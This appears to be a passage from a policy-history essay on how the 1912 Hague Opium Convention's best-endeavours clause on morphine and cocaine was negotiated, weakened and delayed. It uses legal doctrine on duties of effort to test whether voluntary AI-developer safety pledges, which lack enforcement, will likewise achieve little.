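# Best-endeavours duties without enforcement: the 1912 Hague Opium Convention and voluntary AI safety commitments

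## The 1912 clause, the AI pledges and the argument that links them

Twelve states signed the International Opium Convention, the first international treaty on drug control, at The Hague on 23 January 1912. Much of it dealt with opium, but Article 10 dealt with two industrial drugs, morphine and cocaine. In the official English translation, printed in His Majesty's Stationery Office's *The International Opium Convention, 1912, and Subsequent Relative Papers* (1921), the signatories "shall use their best endeavours to control, or to cause to be controlled" everyone who made, imported, sold, distributed or exported these drugs, and the buildings they worked in. A promise of best endeavours is a promise to try hard to achieve something, without guaranteeing success.

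Under this control clause a state had to try to do three things:

- confine manufacture to licensed premises, or else find out where manufacture took place and keep a register;
- make everyone in the trade hold a licence, or else declare their business officially to the authorities;
- make those people enter in their books the quantities they made, imported, sold and exported, with a possible exception for prescriptions and for sales by authorised chemists.

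A state that already had regulations on these points could leave them as they were. A government could therefore succeed completely in its efforts and end up with only a list of factories and a set of ledgers. The measures did not limit how much the factories made or require an official to inspect the ledgers.

Companies that build the most capable AI models have made voluntary public safety promises. Many of these promises look soft in the same way as the 1912 clause, and no outside body was responsible for enforcing them when the companies made them. If the clause achieved little, perhaps the AI promises will too. Whether that follows depends first on what the clause was for.

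### The trade in morphine, heroin and cocaine

Morphine is the main active substance in opium, chemists make heroin from morphine, and cocaine comes from coca leaves. In the early twentieth century all three were ordinary pharmaceutical products. Heroin went on sale in 1898 as a supposedly non-addictive alternative to morphine (United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime [UNODC], 2009).

Few firms made these drugs. In their *Report of the British Delegates to the International Opium Conference* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1912), the delegates at The Hague told their foreign secretary that Germany had "a practical monopoly of cocaine production". They also recorded a German objection that publishing national heroin statistics would reveal one firm's private business, because that firm held so much of the trade.

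"Monopoly" was a little strong, judging by the cocaine seized in India. *Decolonising drugs in Asia* (Mills, 2017) quotes a rough estimate from Bengal, dating from a year or two after 1906, that the German firm Merck had made about 75 per cent of the illicit cocaine seized there and a London firm another 15 per cent. Labels are imperfect evidence of origin. Around 1930, for example, dealers in India passed off a Japanese brand as German because German cocaine fetched more. Still, the labels fit the delegates' picture of a concentrated industry.

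Mills finds that scattered opportunists supplied the Indian cocaine market before the First World War, not an organised ring run by Merck or anyone else. They bought cocaine legally in Europe, where it was barely regulated, and carried it to places where the law had made it scarce and expensive. It arrived with sailors and by post. When an excise officer in Calcutta posed as a smuggler and asked a Glasgow firm for 1,000 ounces, the firm offered it at 25 rupees an ounce. The control clause addressed this movement of lawfully manufactured drugs into illicit trade, which is called diversion.

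India's experience shows why an importing country could not stop cocaine smuggling alone. Bengal restricted cocaine to medical use in 1900, and by the autumn of 1906 similar rules covered all of British India. Yet in 1907 Bombay customs reported that a search of a single mail delivery at Delhi had found 44 packages of cocaine. In 1912 officers in the Bombay Presidency seized over 148 pounds of the drug, more than four times the roughly 34 pounds that dealers sold there legally that year. The British government concluded in its instructions to its delegates that import bans were too easy to evade, so the producing countries had to control manufacture and distribution at home.

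China's government was trying to stamp out opium smoking with British help, and the British feared that smokers would switch to morphine and cocaine. Some smokers already took morphine without knowing it. Dr Wu Lien-Teh, a Chinese delegate at The Hague, presented chemical analyses of so-called anti-opium remedies. Nearly all contained opium or morphine, including some whose sellers had promised they did not.

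### From Shanghai to The Hague

Three years earlier, in February 1909, delegates from thirteen governments met in Shanghai as the International Opium Commission. According to *The Traffic in Narcotics*, a history by Anslinger, the US Commissioner of Narcotics, and Tompkins, a federal prosecutor, the United States had called the meeting out of concern about addiction in the Philippines, which it then ruled. The delegates could only advise their governments, a compromise that got most of the colonial powers to attend, according to UNODC's *This day in history the Shanghai Opium Commission 1909* (2009).

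The commission unanimously passed nine non-binding resolutions. In one, it said the unrestricted manufacture and sale of morphine was already "a grave danger" and urged every government to take "drastic measures" at home. That resolution also covered other opium derivatives, but not cocaine, which comes from a different plant.

The United States then proposed a second conference, this time with delegates who could sign a treaty. Britain agreed to attend on condition that the conference also considered strict limits on the manufacture of morphine and cocaine. Twelve countries met at The Hague from 1 December 1911: Britain, China, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Persia, Portugal, Russia, Siam and the United States. Austria-Hungary had been at Shanghai but stayed away. So did Turkey, a large producer of raw opium, and Peru and Bolivia, which grew most of the world's coca.

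The convention they signed has six chapters. The first two cover raw opium and opium prepared for smoking, and the fourth covers China. Chapter III, on medicinal opium, morphine and cocaine, contains the control clause and five other articles, and some are worded more strongly than others.

| Article | Duty | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | "shall enact" | Pharmacy laws that confine the manufacture, sale and use of morphine and cocaine to medical and legitimate purposes |
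| 10 | "best endeavours" | Control of makers, traders and their premises |
| 11 | "shall take measures to prohibit" | Delivery to unauthorised persons inside the country |
| 12 | "best endeavours" | Import by authorised persons only |
| 13 | "best endeavours" | Export to another signatory only when the buyer holds a licence or permit under that country's laws |
| 14 | "shall apply" | The same rules for medicinal opium, heroin, stronger preparations and new derivatives |

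The negotiators had first drafted most of these duties in firm terms and softened them in the last weeks, largely at Germany's request. States accepted firm duties on chemists' domestic sales, but only best-endeavours duties on factory licences, wholesalers' records and cross-border shipments, where diversion took place. The exception is Article 9, whose firm duty also covers manufacture, though it gives no figure for how much manufacture counts as medical.

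Article 14 was firm and, for its time, far-sighted. It covered any preparation with more than 0.2 per cent of morphine or 0.1 per cent of cocaine or heroin, including anti-opium remedies, and any future derivative that "scientific research, generally recognised" showed to be open to similar abuse and similar harm. But it only extended existing rules to other substances, so a state with weak rules for morphine had no duty to regulate heroin more strictly. The article also did not say who would decide when the research on a new drug was good enough.

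### The AI pledges

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. This breadth also raises concerns. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and one that knows a lot of biology might help someone make a weapon. Developers also cannot yet be sure that a model will always do what they intend.

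Companies have responded with voluntary commitments, which are public safety promises that no law required. In July 2023 seven companies made such promises at the White House, including one to have their systems tested before release, partly by outsiders. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. These frameworks usually set risk thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which the developer will add stronger safeguards or stop. Neither agreement set up a body to check on the companies or penalise those that fell short.

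### The argument in steps

The argument from the drug clause to the AI pledges runs as follows.

1. Under the control clause, states owed only effort.
2. No international body checked whether they made the effort, and none could enforce it.
3. The trade in morphine, heroin and cocaine changed little as a result of the clause.
4. The soft wording and the missing machinery were the reason.
5. The voluntary commitments of AI developers have the same soft wording and the same missing machinery.

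Therefore the voluntary commitments, too, will change little.

The claim that states owed only effort is true of Articles 10, 12 and 13, but not of Chapter III as a whole. Anslinger and Tompkins blur this difference by describing best endeavours as the duty attached to the convention's principles in general. Article 9 required states to pass laws confining manufacture to medical and legitimate purposes, whether or not they found this convenient. A government that passed no such law was in breach, even if its duties under the control clause were mild.

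The argument is better supported on the missing machinery. Anslinger and Tompkins regarded the lack of administrative machinery as the convention's "main defect", and UNODC (1964), in the *Bulletin on Narcotics*, likewise found that it provided no international supervision. But Article 21 did oblige the signatories to send one another their drug laws and trade statistics through the Dutch foreign ministry, and Article 24 allowed the Dutch government to call delegates together over problems of enforcement. In December 1920 the Assembly of the League of Nations assigned the League's staff to collect this information and called for an advisory committee on the opium traffic, which first met in May 1921. None of these arrangements carried a penalty, so the claim that nobody could enforce the clause is safer than the claim that nobody ever monitored compliance.

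States signed the 1912 convention, but companies make the AI pledges, and companies answer to courts, customers and national governments in ways that states do not. Some governments have also begun to write parts of the pledges into law. Even if soft, unsupervised promises failed among states in the 1910s, it does not follow that they will fail among firms today.

At first sight, however, the two middle steps are the weakest. The claim that the trade changed little often relies on a 1925 remark by the American political scientist Raymond Buell that the convention had "very little effect", but he was referring to opium smoking in Far Eastern colonies, not to the control clause. The convention also took effect only in February 1915, and then only for China, the Netherlands and the United States. Germany and Britain, the source of much of India's illicit cocaine, took on its duties through the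 peace treaties that followed the First World War, which gave governments up to a year to pass the necessary laws. The clause therefore cannot be blamed for what the main manufacturers sold in 1916, because it did not yet bind them.

Factors other than soft wording and missing enforcement machinery could be the cause. The treaty came into force late, a world war intervened, and important producers did not join at first. Stricter terms might also have led the conference to drop the chapter altogether, as the British delegates feared when they gave way.

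India had a firm law against cocaine, police and excise officers enforced it, and courts handed down heavy sentences. Yet Mills shows that cocaine was still reaching Indian cities three decades after the first bans. One could conclude that the argument overstates what strict rules and enforcement achieve. The British government concluded from the early part of the same record that somebody had to control the factories.

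## What a duty to use best endeavours requires

Someone who promises best endeavours must take every reasonable step towards the stated goal, but does not guarantee success. If they skip an obvious step, they have broken the promise, even if they reach the goal by luck. The control clause therefore required only effort from states, but that effort could be substantial.

Several other kinds of promise are easy to confuse with this one, and most of them also appear in the 1912 convention.

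| Promise | What breaks it | Example in the 1912 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of result | The promised thing does not happen | Article 21: states "shall communicate" their drug laws to one another |
| Best endeavours | The party leaves out a reasonable step | Article 10, the control clause |
| Reasonable endeavours | The party takes no reasonable course towards the goal | None; the phrase belongs to commercial contracts |
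| Statement of intent | Nothing | The preamble: the signatories are "determined" to suppress drug abuse gradually |

### Railways, airports and the English courts

An English tribunal interpreted "best endeavours" in *Sheffield District Railway Co v Great Central Railway Co* (1911), decided the year the Hague conference opened. The Sheffield District Railway owned a short line with two stations, which gave goods traffic a way into Sheffield, and another company ran trains on it. The Great Central Railway then merged with that company and took on its promise to use "best endeavours to develop the through and local traffic" on the line. But the Great Central had many more stations of its own nearby and kept sending goods there. The tribunal held that the Great Central had to treat the Sheffield company no worse than itself, and to leave no stone unturned, within the bounds of reason, to build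 up the line's traffic.

Mr Justice Lawrence said that best endeavours "do not mean second best endeavours", in a passage quoted in the Australian law firm Swaab's *Australian interpretation different to the UK*. But he also set limits. According to CMS's *Best endeavours and reasonable endeavours in commercial contracts*, the Great Central Railway did not have to give the Sheffield line a fixed share of its trade, or annoy its customers so much that they moved to rival routes.

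The Great Central had a good commercial reason not to try, since goods sent to the Sheffield company's stations were lost to its own stations. A government with a profitable drug industry was in a similar position under the control clause. On the 1911 reading, a conflict of interest does not excuse half-hearted effort.

A promise to use "reasonable endeavours" is weaker than a promise to use best endeavours. In 2007 Julian Flaux, sitting as a deputy High Court judge, heard a £15 million dispute between the chemical companies Rhodia and Huntsman. In the passage quoted in Tanfield Chambers' *Gaia Ventures Limited v Abbeygate Helical (Leisure Plaza) Limited*, he said that reasonable endeavours means taking one reasonable course, while best endeavours "probably requires a party to take all reasonable courses". A party that breaks the weaker promise may still have to pay. Out-Law, a legal news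 service, reported that Huntsman had broken its promise by not trying hard enough to provide a guarantee for a power contract.

A duty to use best endeavours can require the promisor to keep performing at a loss. In 2005 the airline Jet2 and Blackpool Airport agreed, in a fifteen-year contract, to use their best endeavours to promote the airline's low-cost flights. For over four years the airport handled flights outside its published hours, although opening for a single flight cost far more than it earned. In October 2010 it gave a week's notice that it would stop. In the High Court's *Jet2.Com Ltd v Blackpool Airport Ltd* (2011), Judge Mackie held that the airport could not abandon the commitment because it had become unprofitable. That reading, he said, would turn the phrase into "the ultimate exclusion clause". The Court of Appeal agreed by a majority, according to HSF Kramer's *Court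 of Appeal decision on best endeavours clause* (2012).

Judge Mackie accepted that a party may not have to sacrifice its own commercial interests when success depends on an outsider, as when a developer must try to get a planning agreement from a council. The airport, however, controlled its own opening hours. A government licensing a factory on its own soil is in the airport's position, while one that needs a foreign government to say which buyers are authorised is closer to the developer's.

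In the Jet2 case, the Court of Appeal said that a court should usually enforce a best-endeavours clause unless its goal is too vague or the parties have given no criteria for judging the effort, according to Building Law Monthly's *Best endeavours*. A court will therefore enforce a promise to try to obtain an export licence, but not a promise to try to reach an agreement. The control clause would probably have passed this test as a contract term, because its goal was control of everyone in the trade and it listed three measures for judging the effort.

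### Duties of effort between states

International law has a similar category called a duty of conduct, which is judged by the effort made, in contrast to a duty of result. This category matters here because no English commercial court would have ruled on the control clause, and the convention's original text was French.

The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained the difference in its advisory opinion *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). "The Area" is the deep seabed beyond national waters. A private company may mine there only if a state sponsors it, and the sponsoring state has a "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the rules. The question was whether the state is responsible for every violation by the company.

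The Chamber read the duty to "ensure" as one "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost", not as a guarantee that private firms will comply. Making states liable for every offence by a private firm would be unreasonable, but treating private conduct as no concern of the state would be unsatisfactory. So "ensure", though it looks much firmer than "endeavour", also required best efforts.

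Quoting an earlier judgment of the International Court of Justice, the Chamber said that those efforts include adopting rules, enforcing them vigilantly, and monitoring public and private operators. It expected more care for riskier activities and said the standard can rise as knowledge improves. A state that disregards plausible signs of danger breaks its duty even if the science is incomplete.

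In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, addressed the same distinction in an advisory opinion on climate change. It found that duties of conduct and of result are both binding, and that neither kind is automatically more onerous. Publishing an inventory of greenhouse gas emissions, for instance, is a duty of result, while co-operating to spread cleaner technology is a duty of conduct. The 1912 convention also contained both kinds. Sending copies of national drug laws to The Hague was a duty of result, and much easier to fulfil than the duty of conduct to try seriously to control a drug industry.

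Under the Court's test, a state breaks a duty of conduct if it fails to use all the means at its disposal. Those means depend on its capabilities, so a rich state with a large civil service owes more than a poor one. By this standard Germany, with its chemical industry and health department, would have owed more under the control clause than Siam. The Court also expected states to back their regulation of private firms with effective monitoring and enforcement.

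Both opinions are evidence that a promise of effort can have legal force. But they are advisory, and they deal with environmental law a century after The Hague. They cannot establish what the German or British government thought it was signing in 1912.

### Showing that somebody did not try

The complaining party must identify a reasonable step that the other side could have taken but did not. The test is usually objective. In a case Judge Mackie discussed about a lost fishing boat, the question was what an ordinarily competent skipper would have done. In *Malik Co v Central European Trading Agency*, as summarised by Trans-Lex, a seller had to use best endeavours to get an export licence, and the judge found on the evidence that it had not done so.

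The best evidence of effort is often in the promisor's own files. In the High Court case *Gaia Ventures Ltd v Abbeygate Helical (Leisure Plaza) Ltd* (2018), a developer had promised to use reasonable endeavours to meet conditions for a building project in Milton Keynes. If the conditions were met within ten years, it would owe £1.4 million to an ice-rink company, which later sold its right to payment to Gaia. They were all met four days after the deadline. Internal emails referred to the "haircut" the other side would have to accept, and the judge thought it beyond dispute that the developer had considered how to reduce or avoid its obligations.

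A court can order a company to hand over such emails, but nobody could order a government to hand over comparable records under the 1912 convention. Indian customs officers could count the parcels of cocaine that arrived, but they could not see how hard a European ministry was trying to stop them. A duty of effort therefore needs outside inspection more than a duty of result does, because outsiders can often see for themselves whether a result was achieved.

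The complaining state would not have to prove that the lack of effort caused harm, because the International Court of Justice requires causation for reparation but not for finding a breach. The Court also held that the main climate treaties protect a common interest, so any party may complain when another fails in its duties. According to Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change*, a state that has suffered no injury can demand that the breach stop and not recur, but it cannot claim reparation for itself.

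The 1912 convention might count as a treaty of this sort, since its preamble calls the project a "humanitarian endeavour". But the judgment the Court quoted for the general idea dates from 1970. In the 1910s and 1920s the natural complainant was a government whose territory was receiving the drugs, such as China's. It could raise the matter through diplomats or hope that the Dutch would call a meeting, but the convention did not name a court.

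### Obligation, precision and delegation

So far "binding" has covered several things at once. Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik and colleagues (2000) pulled them apart in *The Concept of Legalization*, an article on how far international agreements resemble law. They used three measures:

- Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties. It runs from norms that are expressly not law up to fully binding rules.
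- Precision is how exactly the rule defines the conduct it requires.
- Delegation is how far the parties have given outsiders the power to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes or make further rules.

Each measure is a matter of degree, and a rule can score high on one and low on another. The table roughly rates four of the promises discussed so far. One is an ordinary contract, which the article was not about, but the measures fit it well enough.

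| Promise | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9 of the 1912 convention | Firm: "shall enact" pharmacy laws | Low: no figure for medical need | Almost none |
| Article 10, the control clause | Binding, but only to effort | Fairly high: registers, declarations, ledgers | Almost none |
| A sponsoring state's duty over seabed mining | Binding, but only to effort | Moderate: laws and measures must be "reasonably appropriate" | High: an international authority controls the mining, and a tribunal interprets the rules |
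| Blackpool Airport's promise to Jet2 | Binding, but only to effort | Low: no mention of opening hours | High: the courts |

Article 9 used a strong verb but delegated almost no authority to outside bodies. Although the wording of Blackpool Airport's promise was soft and vague, the airline got an injunction within weeks. The control clause was softer than Article 9 but more precise, so a government had a clearer idea of what it was supposed to attempt.

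### A tonne of heroin

Suppose a state has joined the convention and keeps a register of drug factories. One registered firm makes heroin. It has declared its business, as the law requires, and it keeps books, but no official ever visits or asks to see them. The government then learns that the firm has shipped a tonne of heroin, enough for 200 million five-milligram doses, to a country without import rules. Has the state broken its promise?

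The convention covered heroin, because Article 14 extended the rules for morphine to it. The state appears to have complied with the three listed measures, since a register and a declaration were enough and no one was required to inspect the books.

The state's difficulty is that the opening sentence of Article 10 asked for best endeavours "to control" makers and exporters. The state could argue that the three measures define control, and that a duty of effort does not extend to things the parties never agreed. The UK Supreme Court took a similar line in *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (Gatehouse Chambers, 2024), where a shipowner bound to make reasonable endeavours did not have to accept performance that differed from the contract. On the other reading, control requires more than the three measures, and a government that makes a firm keep a ledger but never inspects it has omitted an obvious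 step. This second reading seems better, because listing factories does not control the people who run them, but it is open to dispute.

The government's position gets worse once it knows about the shipment. If it does nothing and a second tonne follows, it has ignored a plain warning, which the Seabed Disputes Chamber would count as a breach. It may also have few means of acting. It could withdraw a licence, but a registered firm may not have one, so the government might need a new law to stop the next shipment.

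Article 13 covered only exports to other parties to the convention, so it did not apply if the heroin went to a country that had not joined. If the country had joined, the exporting state had to try to confine shipments to licensed buyers. With no import rules there, nobody could hold a licence, so read literally, the article meant that the exporting state should have tried to stop every shipment. The exporting state could fairly complain that the buyer's government had neglected its own duty under Article 12 to try to restrict imports, but that would hardly justify sending the heroin.

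Replacing "shall use their best endeavours" with "shall" would matter if the buyer's country had joined the convention. An exporting state with no export rule would then be in breach, and it could no longer plead that it had drafted a bill and parliament had rejected it. If the country had not joined, Article 13 would still not apply. Article 10 would now require the state to adopt the three measures, but it has already adopted them, and they do not mention inspection. The state would also have to "control" the firm outright, but there would still be nobody appointed to settle the argument over what "control" means.

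Suppose instead that the wording stays soft and the parties appoint an international inspector who can read the firm's books and publish what they contain. The inspector finds the tonne, and the government has to explain to the other parties what it did to prevent the shipment. A firmer verb would not have produced that explanation, and an inspector would not have closed the gap in Article 13 for countries outside the convention. Soft wording and the lack of a way to check compliance are therefore separate defects.

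## How the drug clause was weakened and delayed

Britain went to The Hague with five firm proposals on morphine and cocaine. Only one, on domestic sales, was nearly as strong in the signed treaty. The fullest account of what happened to the rest is the British delegates' report, which His Majesty's Stationery Office published in November 1912. They were writing to a foreign secretary who had disliked the final wording, so they had a motive to show that nobody could have done better and that the German government was to blame. But they printed the successive drafts, and some of the telegrams and letters between London and The Hague survive, so much of their account can be checked.

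### The British plan

Three of the delegates worked out a plan in London with trade and customs officials on 27 November 1911, four days before the conference opened, according to minutes of the Foreign Office (1911). The delegates' instructions listed five measures:

- Every maker of morphine or cocaine, and every dealer, would need a licence, and anyone working without one would face a penalty.
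- Makers and dealers would record each transaction, with the quantity and the names and addresses of suppliers and buyers. A government officer could inspect the record.
- Nobody could sell the drugs to a person without authority to buy them.
- Customs officers could hold an imported consignment until they were satisfied that the recipient had authority to receive it.
- Nobody could export the drugs without showing customs a certificate from the destination country that the recipient had authority to import them.

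The export rule applied to every foreign country, whether or not it joined the convention. It was an early form of the import certificate, which the importing government issues and the exporting state requires before it lets a consignment leave. Under such a rule, the Glasgow firm that offered 1,000 ounces of cocaine to a supposed smuggler in Calcutta would have needed a certificate from the Indian authorities to ship it lawfully. British customs would only have had to ask the exporter for the certificate, whereas Indian officers had to find the parcel among thousands of others. The drug treaty of 1925 revived the idea.

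### The December bargain

German delegates objected at once that Germany already controlled the trade well at home, and they did not want to sacrifice a profitable industry for the benefit of countries that had stayed away from the conference. They said that countries with a smuggling problem could tighten their own police and customs. The British answered that India and China had tried this and it was not enough.

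The British and German delegations settled most of the dispute in private before the British put anything to the full conference. The Germans accepted licences and record-keeping. In return, the British agreed that the treaty would not mention penalties or an officer's right to inspect the records, since each country could decide those matters for itself.

The British also gave up the customs measure. German delegates said that their country's long frontiers and enormous railway system would make any specific duty on its customs service oppressive. They also rejected the export certificate, arguing that twelve states could not set themselves up as regulators of the whole world's trade or judge the laws of countries outside the treaty. Exporters would therefore need a licensed buyer only if the buyer was in another signatory state.

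The conference passed the resulting British resolutions unanimously, and the drafting committee turned them into articles with firm wording. In late December the Foreign Office (1911) sent the draft to the Colonial Office, saying it expected no "alterations in substance" in January. But on 3 January the Board of Trade (1912), the British ministry for commerce, pointed out that the draft lacked the rule officials had discussed in London on exports to countries outside the convention. The final treaty lacked it as well.

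| Subject | British plan, November 1911 | Draft, December 1911 | Signed text, January 1912 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | A licence for every maker | "Shall limit" manufacture to designated premises | Best endeavours to confine it to licensed premises, or to keep a register of factories |
| Makers and dealers | Licence, with a penalty for working without one | "Shall require" a licence | Best endeavours to require a licence, a permit or an official declaration |
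| Records | Every transaction, with names, open to inspection | "Shall require" a record of all transactions | Best endeavours to require a record of quantities made, imports, sales and exports |
| Imports | Customs may hold a consignment | "Shall forbid" import by unauthorised persons | Best endeavours to restrict import to authorised persons |
| Exports to signatories | Certificate from the destination country | States "bind themselves to prohibit" export to unlicensed buyers | Best endeavours to prevent it |
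| Exports to other countries | Certificate from the destination country | No rule | No rule |

Britain had therefore lost inspection, customs powers and control over exports to outsiders before it separately lost the draft's firm verbs.

### The return from Berlin

During the Christmas recess the German delegates consulted their government. On 9 January they told the British that the December articles were too categorical for the German constitution. The Reichstag, the imperial parliament, would have to ratify the convention, which would then become German law. But the articles mostly dealt with matters that belonged to the individual German states. The Bundesrat, the council of those states, was unlikely to put them before the Reichstag, and the Reichstag was unlikely to ratify them.

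The Germans also had an administrative reason. Some of their states did not license chemical works or other dangerous industries. A firm only had to notify the authorities, who could intervene if they thought it necessary.

The first German rewrite replaced "shall limit" and "shall require" with a French phrase meaning "shall take care, as far as possible". Under it, the authorities would merely note where factories were. A firm could notify the authorities instead of getting a licence, and the text listed notification first, as if it were the normal course. The British rejected the rewrite, complaining that it "whittled down the original articles far too much".

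The two delegations then looked for wording that would work in three languages. They used the English "will use their best endeavours" and the German *nach Möglichkeit darauf Bedacht nehmen*, roughly "to have regard to it as far as possible", as their standard. For the official French text, the British suggested *s'efforceront*, "shall strive". The Germans hesitated because the word seemed to imply "an undesirable amount of coercion", and agreed only after several meetings.

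The German phrase still contained the qualification "as far as possible", which the British had just refused to accept in French. An official in Berlin working from the German might have thought the duty milder than in the French text. Still, the Germans are unlikely to have spent several meetings resisting a word they thought imposed no real duty. This is consistent with the later legal view that a promise of best endeavours can be demanding.

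The British restored licensing as the first option, with notification as the alternative. They also restored the duty to confine manufacture to designated premises, but a government could keep a register instead.

The rewrite also merged four duties into one. In the December draft, the duty to have makers and their premises controlled was in a separate article from the duties on designated premises, licences and records. The new Article 10 began with control and made the other three duties into measures to take "with this object". In December, control must have meant something more than licences and ledgers, because those had their own articles. After the merger, a government could argue that the three measures were all that control meant. If it had taken them, it could then claim to have tried to control a heroin maker even if it never inspected the firm's ledger.

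A smaller change affected exports. The December draft required any government that wanted the benefit of the export rule to tell exporting countries which of its buyers held licences. Under the final text, governments "may" send such lists. Without a list, an exporting state could not easily tell a licensed buyer from a smuggler posing as one.

In a telegram of 12 January, the British Foreign Office (1912) said that the amendments would "greatly diminish utility of Convention". It reluctantly allowed the delegates to accept them, but only if there was no other way to reach agreement and the convention also postponed the duty to enforce its restrictions.

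The German delegate Grünenwald presented the amendments on 16 January and described them as really verbal changes that would not affect the spirit of the original. The British recorded their hope that Germany would apply the articles as if the December wording still stood. Seven delegations voted for the new text and four abstained. The British report does not name the four or explain why the count covers only eleven of the twelve states at the conference.

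Two days later the Germans added their own interpretation to the minutes. Under it, each government could define "importation" and "exportation" to suit its own circumstances. The measures need not apply to carriers and shippers, and no state had to set up controls at its frontier or through its customs service. Since cocaine reached India by ship and by post, this left out much of the route the drugs took.

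### How far the German reasons explain the change

The constitutional difficulty was real enough that Switzerland, also a federal state, raised it. In October 1912 the Swiss government declined to join, writing that a few chemical works in the country made morphine and cocaine, but that the cantons supervised them and the federal government had no power to regulate the matter. *Report to the Secretary of State on the Second International Opium Conference*, by Wright, Bryce and Kollen, reprints the letter.

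Yet Germany accepted firm wording in Article 9 of the same chapter, which required laws limiting the manufacture of morphine and cocaine to medical and legitimate purposes. If the Empire could promise that, it is hard to see why it could not promise to make every factory either hold a licence or declare itself. German law may already have satisfied Article 9, which excused states with existing laws. But Germany also softened the export article, which its explanation about licensing chemical works did not cover.

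The December draft covered codeine, a milder drug also found in opium. In a dispute unrelated to the constitution, the Germans moved to strike it out, arguing that there was no evidence it was addictive. They lost by eight votes to two. On 19 January they tried again, saying they could not vote for the clause covering new drugs unless codeine was removed. Most delegations abstained, partly because their scientific members were absent, and the conference dropped codeine for the sake of unanimity. The Germans also had the words "generally recognised" added to the test for new drugs.

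All of these episodes are consistent with a commercial motive. Hamilton Wright, the American delegate who had run his government's opium diplomacy, observed in 1912 that morphine and cocaine were a serious question for Germany because of the money invested in making them, not because Germans abused them. The constitutional objection was probably sincere, but it also protected the industry. Once the other delegations had decided they needed Germany's agreement, it made little difference which reason mattered more to the German government.

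### Britain and the missing machinery

Britain played a larger part than Germany in removing the enforcement machinery. The United States had circulated a provisional agenda of fourteen items, the last of which was whether an international commission should carry out any agreement. Britain refused to discuss that item, which ruled out an international body before the delegates had met. It also refused to discuss a mutual right to search ships, measures against drug traffickers' misuse of national flags, or a review of the old opium treaties.

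The British delegates did not explain the refusal, but their other instructions suggest a motive. They were told not to discuss Britain's opium arrangements with China, or any resolution on how India regulated opium at home. A commission responsible for the whole convention could have looked into both. The Canadian Senate Special Committee on Illegal Drugs' *The International Legal Environment*, which summarises the work of later historians, holds that Britain brought manufactured drugs into the conference partly to deflect attention from Indian opium, and that it also hoped a fair treaty would help its drug firms compete with Germany's.

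The delegates' account of British altruism and German obstruction is too simple, because British firms also had a trade to protect. Murray Stuart, a member of Hong Kong's legislature, complained in October 1910 that London was making the colony give up opium revenue while English firms sent morphine to the East. The colony's government had told him that more than 7,000 pounds of morphine had arrived between March and September, all of it from London. The British proposals could still have been sincere, since inspected ledgers and export certificates would have constrained London's exporters as well as German ones, and India was suffering from smuggled cocaine.

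It is uncertain how much the loss of the commission mattered to the conference. The American agenda included only the question of whether a commission was advisable, and gave it no powers, budget or staff. Other governments might have rejected the idea, or reduced it to an office that collected reports.

The Americans proposed a more modest check on governments, an exchange of statistics on the drug trade. Britain strengthened this proposal by having the conference add that the figures should draw on the sales registers of licensed firms as well as on customs returns, which missed much of the trade. Stuart pointed out that Chinese customs had recorded about 195 pounds of imported morphine in 1902 and only 120 ounces in 1904, while everyone knew that consumption was rising enormously.

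The British planned to combine firms' figures so that nobody could work out one company's sales. But this protects a company only if the country has several firms, and the more one company dominated a drug, the harder it was to publish useful figures without revealing its sales. In January the Germans raised their objection about the dominant heroin firm, and the conference went back to a general duty to exchange trade statistics.

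### Waiting for everyone else

The conference also had to decide when the duties would begin. From the first week, delegates worried that outsiders would pick up any trade the twelve governments gave up. On 14 December the French delegate Guesde warned that Peru and Bolivia, which grew coca, might start making cocaine, and that smugglers might ship drugs through Trieste, then an Austro-Hungarian port.

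The drafting committee's first scheme let states ratify as soon as they were ready and invited outsiders to join afterwards. In January the German delegate Delbrück proposed instead that no state ratify until every other state in Europe and America had joined. He argued that a dozen states could not control a worldwide trade, and that the Reichstag would hesitate to ratify without knowing what outsiders would do. Sir William Collins, for Britain, replied that this could mean indefinite delay. On 11 January the British Delegation (1912) telegraphed that waiting for every outsider to join, and then another year, would almost certainly produce nothing without a new conference.

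The compromise became Articles 22 to 24, which set out a long procedure:

1. The Dutch government would invite thirty-four other states to sign.
2. If any had not signed by 31 December 1912, those that had would meet and decide whether to ratify anyway.
3. The convention would take effect three months after the last signatory had ratified.
4. Governments would then have six months to draft the necessary laws, and in general to lay them before their parliaments.
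5. The parties would agree on a date for the laws to take effect.

One reluctant signatory could delay the rest at the third step, and any party could do so again at the fifth. The Canadian Senate committee attributes the delay to Germany, which it says would not sign until the others accepted that every state must ratify first. The British report partly supports this, because Delbrück's plan was the stricter one.

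The British government also wanted delay. The Board of Trade argued that Britain should not have to enforce restrictions until it could see how far other states would go, and the Foreign Office would accept the softer wording only with such a postponement. In its telegram of 12 January, the Foreign Office also proposed requiring each state to declare beforehand exactly how far it could enforce the restrictions. The signed text allowed the postponement but left out the declaration.

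A competitor clause lets a party relax or postpone its duty if rivals do not accept the same duty. Such clauses have since appeared in some AI developers' safety frameworks. In 1912 it was reasonable to fear that production would move to countries without the duty. Closing a factory in Darmstadt would not have saved anyone in Calcutta if another had opened in Lima. But under the convention's procedure, a state that hesitated because of its rivals gave them a reason to hesitate too.

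### From signature to force

Twenty-two of the thirty-four invited states had signed by July 1913, when the second conference met at The Hague. Turkey had refused, citing financial reasons, and Greece had refused without giving a reason. Austria-Hungary, Norway and Sweden said they would need new laws first.

The conference told these three that signing, ratifying, drafting laws and enforcing them were "four distinct stages", so they could sign at once. It added that nearly all the existing signatories also had laws left to draft. It told the Swiss that the first conference had already chosen wording that allowed for federal constitutions. The loose text had become an argument for signing, because a government could join without having to do much soon.

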